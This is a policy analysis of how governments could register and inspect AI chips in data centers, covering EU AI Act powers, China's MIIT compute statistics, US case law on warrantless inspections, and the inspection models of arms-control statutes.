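None of the four articles requires anyone to register a chip, but the Commission learns something about compute from the AI Act. A developer must notify it when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or when the developer knows that it will. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed, 1,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 16 weeks and 16,000 in one week. The developer's documents must also state how long training took, so the office could estimate how many chips the developer used. It would still not know where those chips were, who owned them or what other chips the developer had.

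These duties depend on where a company sells its model, not on where the hardware is. The office can ask an American developer about a training run in Texas, but it can't use Article 91 to ask a data centre landlord in Frankfurt what hardware the building holds. A cloud company that rents out 50,000 chips but develops no models has nothing to report.

The articles also don't mention entering a building. The 2024 text of the AI Act might still allow it, because it gives the office the powers of a product safety authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. EU product law lets such authorities visit business premises unannounced, but these visits are for checking whether a product follows the rules, so an inspector who counted server racks would probably exceed those powers.

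As a result, the Commission can do little to check a developer's compute figures against its hardware. Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers urged EU leaders, in an open letter described by Uuk, to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use. A chip register would help, because the number of chips, their speed and the training time set an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used.

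### Where EU law lets officials in

EU lawmakers have chosen to give the Commission powers of entry in other fields. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs competition cases, Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a seal broken overnight. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms and also lets its officials demand explanations of algorithms and IT systems.

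| Law | Who must answer | Entry to premises | Maximum fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | No | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Competition law | Companies in general | Yes | 1 percent of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms, and others likely to have relevant information | Yes | 1 percent of turnover, plus daily penalties |

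The AI Act therefore has the highest fine for refusing to answer, but the weakest means of checking whether an answer is true. That may be reasonable for software, since experts can test a model from their own office, but they can't count chips from there.

Nuclear law is a closer model for a registry than competition law. In competition cases the Commission needs grounds for suspicion before it inspects, while a registry's staff would have to make routine visits to companies that had done nothing wrong. The Euratom Treaty gives Commission inspectors access at all times to places with nuclear material, and they check operators' accounts of that material across the EU. These inspectors work in the Commission's energy department, which also supports the development of small reactors, so the Commission already combines accounting with promotion in nuclear energy. However, its count of chips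 would lack the outside verification that the IAEA provides for its nuclear figures.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill the European Commission proposed on June 3, aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Any member country where companies are building data centers would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". The government would carry out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a shared permit. Decisions on individual projects there could take no more than 12 months.

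Article 15 of the bill requires the Commission to monitor the compute available in the EU, the demand for data centers and the gap between them. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) describes this as a plan to collect and analyze information, but the bill doesn't oblige operators to supply any.

According to the financial statement attached to the bill, contract staff would manage an annual study of computing capacity across Europe. The proposed indicators include megawatts of computing equipment in each country and the total speed of general-purpose and AI hardware. The speed indicator would be an improvement on the energy database, which has no field for AI chips. But both indicators are totals, so they could not show that 24 chips were missing from a particular building.

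The planned resources are also modest. The Commission expects the whole act to need 25 full-time staff, ten of them new. From 2031, DG CNECT's annual operating budget for it would be €427,000, roughly the 2025 price of 16 H100 chips, not counting salaries and services that charge fees.

The Commission asked for stronger powers elsewhere in the same bill. Under that part, cloud companies could apply for recognition that their services are safe from foreign control. To check their claims, national authorities could demand information, inspect business premises or ask a court to order an inspection, and impose fines. They could therefore enter a data center to investigate who controls a cloud service, but the official counting Europe's AI chips would have to rely on whatever a consultant could find out.

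### Could the monitoring become a registry?

The bill isn't law yet. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents national governments, so either could propose changes. The smallest useful amendment would require operators to report their chips by model and site, set a fine for false reports, and give officials the right to enter sites and count the chips.

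A government could start with acceleration zones. Developers want the faster permits, so the government could require a chip inventory in return, with updates whenever the hardware changed. This would cover only new sites, and a company could avoid it by building outside a zone.

The harder problem is that the Commission would have a stake in the result of the count. Under the bill, it could use a shortage of compute to identify new acceleration zones and to give projects priority status. Officials who want more data centers therefore have some reason to count existing capacity cautiously, but a few years later, when they have to show progress toward tripling it, they would have a reason to count generously. Someone has to decide whether to include half-empty data halls and old chips, and the registry needs to apply the same rule in both years.

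DG CNECT would also assess its own monitoring, because the bill creates no separate body to check it. The results would go from the department to Virkkunen and then to the other commissioners. Parliament can question the commissioners, but it can only dismiss them all together, by a two-thirds vote. The European Court of Auditors could examine whether the Commission had spent the money well, but it has no power to inspect private data centers.

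### Independence for national authorities only

Article 70 of the AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them enough money and skilled staff and report on those resources every two years. The independence requirement is limited, because the article doesn't stop a government from putting the authority under a ministry that promotes AI. Spain's AI supervision agency, for example, belongs to the ministry for digital transformation.

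The AI Act has no equivalent article for the AI Office. The EU treaties do require commissioners to be independent and forbid them to take instructions from any government. That is valuable protection for a registry, since a French or German minister could not order the Commission to hide a cluster, but it doesn't separate the Commission from its own industrial policy.

EU data protection law is much stricter. It requires privacy regulators to act with complete independence, and in 2010 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case brought by the Commission, that Germany had broken this rule by letting state governments oversee some of them. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to hinder the regulators' work, even without proof of interference. If lawmakers applied the same standard to a chip registry, they could hardly leave it in DG CNECT.

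However, they would not have to create a new agency. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is also a Commission department, but its director-general alone decides its methods and when it publishes. The EU widened Eurostat's access to governments' accounts in 2010, after Greece understated its budget deficit. Eurostat could publish a more trustworthy total than DG CNECT, but its confidentiality rules would stop it from passing a company's return to an enforcer, as EIA's rules would. A better arrangement would give the head of a separate registry unit Eurostat's control over methods and publication, and give the unit's inspectors the right to enter premises that the Commission already has in competition cases.

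## China's industry ministry as counter of computing power

China counts its AI computing power more often than the United States, Britain or the EU do. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces a national total about every quarter, and it has told all 31 provinces to connect to an automated monitoring system by the end of 2026. MIIT also writes the plans to expand computing power, so the same officials set the target and report progress toward it.

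### The published total

At the end of September 2026 China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", 146 percent more than a year earlier, as Zhou and Zhao (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, and "intelligent" refers to AI chips rather than ordinary processors. MIIT specified 16-bit numbers when it announced the June figure, according to Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*. Dividing by an H100's speed on such numbers gives a rough conversion:

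| Date | EFLOPS | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The total does not show how many chips it covers. The September figure could also come from about 17.5 million H20s, the slower chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

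Earlier figures are even harder to interpret. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, while *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for six months later. China is very unlikely to have installed that many chips in half a year. Older Chinese statistics generally used 32-bit numbers, on which an H100 is about 15 times slower, so MIIT probably changed the unit. The 90 EFLOPS could mean 1.3 million H100s if it was measured in the 32-bit unit, or 91,000 if it was measured in the newer one.

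CAICT, the research academy of China's industry ministry (MIIT), published two totals for computing power in 2021. Its 2022 index, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, gives 140 EFLOPS for data centers and 202 EFLOPS for computing devices. The second figure is based on six years of server shipments, so it can include machines outside data centers, but it doesn't show where any of them are.

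### From racks to individual cards

The government also counts "standard racks", each with 2.5 kilowatts of equipment. China had 13.73 million of them at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report that CCPIT (2026) summarizes. That is about 34 gigawatts, but the total covers every kind of computing.

The totals draw on a register of sites. For its 2024 survey, MIIT had operators enter each center of more than 100 standard racks in an online "computing power registration system", according to a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). That threshold equals 250 kilowatts, which is enough to power about 200 H100s and is half the threshold for the EU's database.

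MIIT ordered a second survey in 2025, on chips, together with the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the National Data Administration, which works under the planning agency. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, in *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), told operators to report how many chips they had on March 31 and what share were Chinese. The survey also covered sites that companies were still building or planning. Operators were responsible for the accuracy of their answers and in principle could not change them after submission. That last rule is bad for a registry because it discourages honest operators from correcting mistakes.

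The most detailed record is a local one in Xiamen, a city in southeastern China. The Xiamen Computing Power Scheduling Service Platform's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) specifies what data centers send to the platform. Every day they report the ID, brand, model and speed of each accelerator card and the server that holds it. They also name their customers, break down each customer's use between Chinese and Nvidia hardware, and report hour by hour how busy the chips were. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues asks governments for less information, and only every 90 days.

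Xiamen's system would still need changes before it could serve as a chip registry. The sample IDs look like software-generated numbers rather than manufacturers' serial numbers, so an operator could replace a card and keep its ID. The platform exists to match customers with computing power for rent, so a company that uses all its chips itself may never connect to it. Shanghai similarly requires companies that want to supply computing power through its platform to report the type and scale of that power, according to the Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026).

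### Two national systems

MIIT is connecting local platforms to its China Computing Power Platform, which it developed with CAICT. Ten provinces had joined by August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). The January 2026 order to connect the rest also covers the most important computing companies and calls for checks on data quality (Wang and Sun, 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*).

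The National Data Administration has a separate source of data on computing power. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) cites Gao Wen, director of a state laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying that a live database for the administration already includes 70 percent of the country's computing power. The database shows whether each center is running. The administration and its parent, the planning commission, lead the effort to join data centers into one national network. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the current five-year plan calls for more of this integration, including data centers in the west that serve customers in the east.

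If the two systems collect their data independently, comparing them would be a useful check. But both keepers want the network to grow, and neither publishes its list of sites.

### Reasons to count too much

A ministry that promotes AI may have more reason to exaggerate its country's computing power than to hide it. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), set annual growth targets for 2023 to 2025. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that MIIT's new plan targets 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 and calls for clusters of at least 100,000 accelerators. At September's growth rate, China would reach the 2030 target in early 2028, so MIIT has little need to inflate its figures for now.

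Local officials have a stronger incentive because provinces compete. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the province had 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025 and ranked second in a national index. But that capacity was only 4 percent of the national total at the time, not much more than an average province's share. Jiangsu may be using the older unit. If so, anyone adding up provincial reports would be mixing two units that can differ by a factor of 15.

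Some rules also raise the figures. Where a manufacturer gives a range for a card's speed, Xiamen tells operators to enter the maximum. Its headline usage rate counts a chip as in use once a customer has rented it, even if it sits idle. MIIT could roughly double its total by measuring speed with 8-bit numbers instead, as chipmakers often do in their advertising.

Nobody has publicly shown that a national total was false. There is better evidence that many data centers had too few customers. In 2024 CAICT was reporting that China had 26 percent of the world's computing power, while a research body under the planning commission found that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their processor capacity, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). The second figure covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. By July 2025 the planning commission was assessing the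 whole sector after a three-year building boom, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). It had also tightened its scrutiny of new projects, Developing Telecoms reported.

CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that use varied widely and that centers built by local governments or state investment platforms had the most room to improve (CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025)). MIIT reported in July 2026 that 71.4 percent of rack space was occupied, but an occupied rack may hold equipment that nobody uses.

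Big technology companies, meanwhile, are short of computing power. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had long lacked enough. Tencent spent less than it planned in 2025 because it couldn't buy enough chips. Some computing centers may still sit idle because their chips are old or they are too far from customers.

A registry should count idle chips, because their owners could start using them at any time. Underuse is therefore not evidence of a false count. It does show that when officials treat capacity as an achievement, some of it goes unused. A registry's keeper should not have to report progress toward a growth target in the same announcement as the count.

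### Nuclear accounts under the same ministry

China separates nuclear safety regulation from nuclear promotion, but does not separate nuclear material accounting from promotion. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, regulates reactors. The government white paper *Nuclear Safety in China* (China Daily, 2019) lists independence among the principles of this system. The Chinese government's *National Report of China for the 6th Review Meeting* describes the China Atomic Energy Authority in a different chapter, on "nuclear power expansion".

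The atomic energy authority, which belongs to MIIT, also keeps the national accounts of nuclear material and deals with the IAEA. The ministry that counts computing power therefore already combines accounting with promotion in another industry. The safety regulator provides some check, because 1987 regulations require it to approve licenses to hold civilian nuclear material. A further complication is that the civilian agencies that oversee uranium also have military responsibilities (Patton Schell, 2014).

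*The Regulation and Technology of Chinese Nuclear Material Accounting* (2014) says Chinese facilities have reported no losses of nuclear material, and credits operators' rules and manuals for this. Outsiders can do little to confirm it, because China, like the United States, decides which facilities IAEA inspectors may choose from. China used to report its civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA each year, but has not done so since 2017. MIIT could stop announcing its computing total just as easily if the number became sensitive.

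### The commerce ministry's export register

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, created a different kind of record, a register of technology exports. That day, it and the science ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15, but the duty to register exports began immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect.

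MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and also if a foreign party takes over the technology's owner or controller. The requirement covers deals already under way. The form records the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, its purpose and the expected price. MOFCOM wants to understand demand for these exports and guard against risks, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

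The register records technology rather than hardware. CCTV News reports that the controls exclude products made with the listed technologies, so a shipment of 10,000 Huawei chips to Malaysia would not normally appear in it. A transfer of chip designs could appear, because the draft list described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) includes design technology for AI chips with stacked components.

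The final rules may give MOFCOM some information about Chinese data centers abroad. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, companies that build and run their own data centers abroad would get nearly automatic licenses for the technology they take with them. MOFCOM could then learn that a company was building a cluster in Brazil, for example, but it would need another form to find out how many chips were there. Renting out a model over the internet would need no license.

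MOFCOM's draft is more useful as an example of speed. The ministry announced a national register and started it the same day, under an existing foreign trade law. BIS has no such law for chips that stay in the United States.

### What a foreign government could learn

A foreign government can check whether the national total is physically plausible. Including cooling, 2.6 million H100s would need about 4 gigawatts, far less than China's racks can supply, although Chinese chips generally need more power for the same work.

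MIIT's total is harder to reconcile with chip production. In the year to June 2026, it grew by about 1,400 EFLOPS, equivalent to 1.75 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026. Some of the rest would have come from other Chinese chipmakers and from Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones. MIIT may also have counted some existing chips for the first time as more provinces connected to its platform. If it published the number of sites behind each total, outsiders could more easily distinguish new chips from newly counted ones.

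Other comparisons are less useful. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares MIIT's March total with China's share of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. But the ranking measures performance on 64-bit calculations and relies on owners to submit their machines, which Chinese institutions have largely stopped doing.

A treaty that limited computing power would give China an incentive to understate its total rather than overstate it, and its old announcements would become valuable evidence. A government that had boasted of 2.6 million H100 equivalents would struggle to declare only one million. It could still attribute the difference to a change of unit, so negotiators should insist on counts by chip model, which China's 2025 survey suggests it could supply.

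### The case for one strong ministry

China's best argument for having MIIT keep the count is that companies answer the ministry's requests for data. Anyone who rents out data center space needs a telecommunications license from the ministry, which has offices in every province. The European Commission had no similar power over the many data centers that failed to report to its database in the first year.

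The state also owns the three big telecommunications companies, which run many of the largest data centers, and the commission that supervises state firms helped write the 2023 action plan. A separate registry agency would have to negotiate for this access. MIIT's local counterparts already visit some sites. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections include computing facilities above 800 standard racks, enough for about 1,600 H100s, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). The inspectors know the buildings, although they check energy use rather than chips.

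These are strong reasons to expect a fairly complete list of commercial data centers. Another country has much less reason to believe the total MIIT reports, because the ministry's authority over operators does not check the ministry itself.

For years China's provinces reported economic output that added up to more than the national figure, partly because local officials' careers depended on growth. In 2019 the National Bureau of Statistics took over calculating provincial output. It could do the same for computing power, working from operators' chip records rather than provincial totals, while MIIT kept the job of making operators report. That would make it harder for provinces to inflate their figures, but the bureau answers to the same central government as MIIT and could not refuse an order to hide a cluster.

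## The right to enter a private data center

A registry inspector would usually need either the operator's consent or a judge's warrant to enter a data center in the United States. The warrant would be fairly easy to get, because the inspector would only have to show that the registry had chosen the site under a neutral plan, and could do so without suspecting the operator of anything.

These rules come from Supreme Court cases about administrative inspections, which are official visits to check compliance with a regulation. The cases concern apartments, mines, junkyards and hotels, but most of their reasoning also applies to data centers.

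### From apartments to junkyards

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police who want to search a building normally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that they will find signs of a crime in that building. Inspectors who check thousands of buildings for faulty wiring can rarely offer such evidence, because they don't yet know which buildings have the problem.

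In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. But it also redefined probable cause for inspections. A city could now get a warrant based on, for example, the age of the buildings in an area or the time since the last inspection, without evidence about any one apartment. On the same day, the Court extended the warrant requirement to business premises in *See v. City of Seattle*, a case about the owner of a locked warehouse who had refused to let in a fire inspector.

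*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the warrant requirement to federal inspectors. Congress had let workplace safety officials enter almost any business without a warrant, and an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned one away. The government argued that requiring warrants would destroy surprise. The Court disagreed, because an inspector can get a warrant without telling the company (*ex parte*) and then arrive unannounced. To get the warrant, the inspector needs either specific evidence of a violation or proof that the agency chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

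The Supreme Court allows inspections without warrants in a few "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspectors will come. Liquor and gun dealers were the first. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) added mining, where federal law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine. Even there, if a mine's operator refused entry, the inspector could not enter by force and had to ask a federal court for an order.

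The case closest to a chip registry involved a junkyard in Brooklyn. New York required people who dismantled cars to have a license, record every vehicle and major part they acquired or sold, and show officers the records and the stock. When police visited Joseph Burger's yard in 1982, he had neither a license nor a record book. They checked the identification numbers of some of the vehicles and parts against a police database and found stolen items among them. An inspector who scanned serial numbers in a data center and compared them with the registry would be doing much the same thing.

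In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), the majority upheld the search. It set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work properly if inspectors had to get warrants.
3. The law itself does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what the inspectors may search.

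The majority thought surprise inspections were crucial because stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly, so the second condition was easy to meet. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's constitution. A state-run registry might therefore need warrants where a federal one would not.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. Five of the nine justices struck down the duty to show records on demand, because police could arrest an owner who had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. They left the duty to keep the records in place.

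The majority also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It counted only four such industries in 45 years and thought that running a hotel posed no comparable risk to the public. The law professor Rory Little, in *Opinion analysis*, read this as narrowing the older exception for closely regulated industries. Justice Scalia, dissenting, considered spot checks reasonable because the registers deter criminals only if hotels fill them in. Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, who supplied three of the majority's five votes, have since left the Court, so the exception could widen again.

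### Whether AI data centers are closely regulated

AI data centers would probably not qualify for the exception today, because the building codes, environmental permits and, in some places, grid rules they follow also apply to many factories. Congress could not easily make them qualify through the registry law alone. In *Patel*, the majority said the city was wise not to argue that the hotel register law itself made hotels closely regulated.

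The best argument on the other side comes from *Dewey*. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the age of a regulation can't be the only test, because then no new industry could qualify, however dangerous. Its example was nuclear power. The government could argue that a cluster able to train a dangerous AI model belongs in the same category, but it would have to persuade judges that the danger comes from the data center itself. Almost any building can be used for crime, and the Court did not consider that enough to justify treating hotels this way.

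A licensing law would strengthen the argument for warrantless inspections. A gun dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors may look at the stock, and a company that needed a license to run 50,000 H100s would be in a similar position. The argument would still be hard to apply to a university with 16 H100s. Congress would do better to write a warrant procedure into the registry law from the start, because a court ruling against warrantless entry could halt inspections nationwide.

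Requiring warrants would burden the registry only modestly. The Court has assumed since *Barlow's* that most businesses let inspectors in without a warrant, so the registry would need warrants mainly for those that refused or that it wanted to inspect unannounced.

### What the registry would have to show a judge

A neutral plan could require yearly visits to every site with at least 1,000 H100s and to a random sample of smaller ones. It could also require a visit to any site that used 50 percent more power than its declared chips should need. That test would pick out suspicious sites, but it would still be neutral because the registry would apply the same formula to everyone.

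Entering an undeclared site is harder to justify, because heavy electricity use around the clock can make a warehouse look suspicious but doesn't prove that the owner has chips to report. The law should therefore let a judge issue a warrant when specific evidence suggests that the register is incomplete. Electricity records alone might not be enough, but a seller's record of a chip delivery to the same address should be. Aerial photographs could also help. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed officials to photograph a chemical plant from a plane without a warrant, although it ruled in 2001 that police need one to point a thermal camera at a home.

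Surprise matters most at small sites, where the owner could move the chips before inspectors arrive. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 16 of them fit in two servers, which a few people with a van could remove in an hour, while moving 10,000 would take days. For a small site, the registry should get its warrant before it contacts the owner. Both *Barlow's* and *Patel* permit this.

### The chemical weapons law

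The U.S. Congress has already passed a law letting international inspectors into private plants to check compliance with an arms control treaty. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out routine inspections of plants that handle certain chemicals, and "challenge inspections" when another country suspects a violation.

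The government must first ask for consent, which the company can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it refuses, officials seeking a routine inspection can ask a federal judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. They must submit a sworn statement showing that the plant has a duty to report, that the OPCW chose it under the treaty's procedures, and what the inspectors want to see. The judge must promptly issue the warrant if the statement covers everything required. For some less dangerous chemicals, the OPCW chooses plants by weighted random draw, which is a good example of a neutral plan.

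The plant's owner and operator, or whoever is in charge, get written notice with the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the plant. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the bureau seeks a warrant if the plant hasn't agreed to the inspection within four hours. The leader of the bureau's "host team", the Americans who escort the inspectors, decides whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable.

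This order of events would be a problem for inspecting chips, because the company learns of the visit before the government has a warrant and could move the chips in the meantime. It matters less for a chemical plant, because the owner can't hide reactors and pipes overnight.

Congress added several limits that it should reconsider before applying to a registry. For most categories of chemicals, a site can have only one routine inspection a year. For the least sensitive categories, a judge may not approve a visit that would take the national total above 20 a year. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 70 years to visit one data center for each of the 1,400 respondents EIA expects in its survey.

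The law also makes the inspections most likely to expose cheating the hardest to carry out. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. No country is known to have requested such an inspection, so it isn't clear whether an American judge would accept a foreign government's suspicions as probable cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

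The law's limits on who may join an inspection are also worth copying. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. This partly reassures companies that a treaty visit won't become a search for other violations, but the law still lets the government share what it learns with agencies that enforce "any other law". If lawmakers want operators to let inspectors in voluntarily, a registry law should bar this sharing, at least for minor offenses.

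### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors may examine anything relevant to compliance, but they may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. They may look at shipment records, which a chip registry would also need. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* also lists chemical structures and plant designs as secrets. The equivalents in a data center would be the network layout and cooling design, which can reveal how a company trains its models.

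This information is exempt from public records requests, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. A company can sue the US government for compensation if an inspector takes its secrets. Once the company has presented enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. The company must give notice and then wait a year before filing in the federal claims court, but the shift in the burden of proof helps the company because leaks are hard to trace.

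Inspectors and companies can settle many details in advance through a "facility agreement", which lists the areas, computers and records that are open to inspection and those that are not. This is a form of managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. An owner who helped prepare the agreement can still refuse consent on the day of the inspection. A registry could negotiate such agreements with the largest data centers, which would avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

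### The nuclear law of 2006

Congress improved on this model in the 2006 law that implements the US Additional Protocol. The Protocol supplements the country's safeguards agreement by giving the IAEA information about more places and access to them. The law's current text is in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The fines below are the amounts in the two statutes, before any adjustment for inflation.

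| | Chemical weapons law (1998) | Additional Protocol law (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing consent | Allowed for any reason | Allowed for any reason |
| Warrant without suspicion | Administrative, if the site was chosen under the treaty's procedures | Administrative, under a plan with neutral criteria |
| Warrant on suspicion | Criminal, for challenge inspections | Administrative, with specific evidence that a report is wrong or incomplete |
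| Entry with neither consent nor a warrant | No | Possible when the treaty requires two hours' notice or less, if the Constitution allows it |
| Maximum fine for blocking an authorized visit | $25,000 a day | $25,000 a day |
| Maximum fine for missing records or reports | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The 2006 law is the better template for a registry. Its two grounds for a warrant closely follow *Barlow's*, and the second could cover a building that nobody had declared. The law also bars environmental, workplace and mine safety officials from visits to private sites, according to the U.S. Code's *Complementary Access*.

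The two-hour rule exists because IAEA inspectors already at a site may ask to see another building there. A chip inspector might want the same power after noticing a cable running into an undeclared hall. Congress didn't claim that the Constitution always allows such entry. A registry could usually avoid the constitutional question by having an official watch the door while a judge considered a warrant by telephone. In *Patel*, the majority approved of guarding records in a similar way until a hearing.

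The fines are too low to deter data center companies. A company with 10,000 H100s could block inspectors for a year and pay about $9 million in fines, less than 3 percent of what the chips cost in 2025. However, the 1998 law lets a federal court order a company to comply, and a company that defied the order could face much larger penalties for contempt.

### An inspection of a shared data center

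Suppose a landlord owns a building in Ohio with six server halls. A cloud company rents Hall 3, where it has 500 servers containing 4,000 H100s, all of which it owns and has registered. Its customers rent computing time over the internet, except for a bank that keeps 32 chips of its own in a locked cage in the hall. The registry has picked the building at random for inspection, and a judge has issued a warrant for Hall 3 and the cage.

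The inspectors arrive at 8 a.m. with written notices for the landlord, the cloud company and the bank, and ask for consent before using the warrant. The landlord can let them into the lobby and loading dock and show them its own electricity and delivery records. It probably can't consent to a search of Hall 3. The Supreme Court has ruled that a landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's home and that a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's room, and a locked server hall under lease is similar.

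The cloud company's site manager can consent for Hall 3 but not for the bank's cage. Customers who rent computing time have no say in the count, because they control no part of the building. BIS treats anyone who consents to a chemical inspection as vouching for their own authority to consent. That is risky in a shared building, where the only person present at night may be a guard. A registry law should require consent from whoever controls each locked space, and let inspectors use the warrant if that person refuses or can't be found.

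Under the chemical rules, the visit would start with a briefing of at most three hours on safety, layout and confidential areas. The cloud company could use this time to cover screens and the names on customers' equipment. The inspectors would then have the following access:

| What is in the hall | What the inspectors may do |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Count them, scan serial numbers, and photograph labels and rack positions |
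| Inventory, delivery and repair records | Copy entries about chips, with prices removed |
| Electricity readings | Copy them |
| Network and cooling equipment | Look for links to undeclared chips, but photograph only a suspicious link |
| Customers' names and contracts | Nothing, unless a customer owns or controls chips in the hall |
| AI models, code and stored data | Nothing |

Most servers have a small management processor that can list the installed hardware without opening a customer's files. A technician from the cloud company would generate the list while an inspector watched. But the company could have altered the software to report chips that aren't there, so inspectors should also choose some servers and open them.

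Suppose they open 50 of the 500. The chance that they miss every false server is:

chance of missing all = C(500 − false servers, 50) ÷ C(500, 50)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b servers from a. If the company has replaced the chips in 25 servers with older ones, the inspectors have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of those servers. If it has replaced the chips in only three servers, which would otherwise hold 24 H100s, the chance falls to 27 percent. The inspectors would have to open about 315 servers to raise it to 95 percent. Reading the labels inside a server usually means switching it off, which would interrupt customers' work.

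Cryptography could make this less disruptive. An H100 can sign a message with a secret key unique to that chip, and the signature is much harder to fake than a list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the key as the main security problem in proposals to check a chip's location remotely with such a key. A thief with the keys could make missing chips appear to be present, so inspectors would still need to open some servers, but perhaps 50 would be enough.

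If inspectors with a warrant for Hall 3 find 24 chips missing and the cloud company claims to have moved them to Hall 5, the inspectors would need consent or a second warrant to look there. The chemical rules require inspectors to go through their written preliminary findings with the company within 24 hours of finishing, which would give it a chance to explain the gap before anyone else heard about it.

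Under a compute treaty, foreign inspectors might join the visit. The registry's staff would then act as the host team and settle disputes about access on the spot.

### Keeping customers' data closed

A 1986 federal law generally forbids cloud companies from giving the government the contents of customers' files without legal process, usually a warrant. A count doesn't need those contents, so the registry law should not conflict with the 1986 law. But an inspector might see something by accident, such as a customer's name on a screen next to the name of a drug. In *Burger*, the majority saw no constitutional problem with inspectors finding evidence of other crimes. Congress could still forbid registry staff from recording or passing on customer data, with an exception for threats to life.

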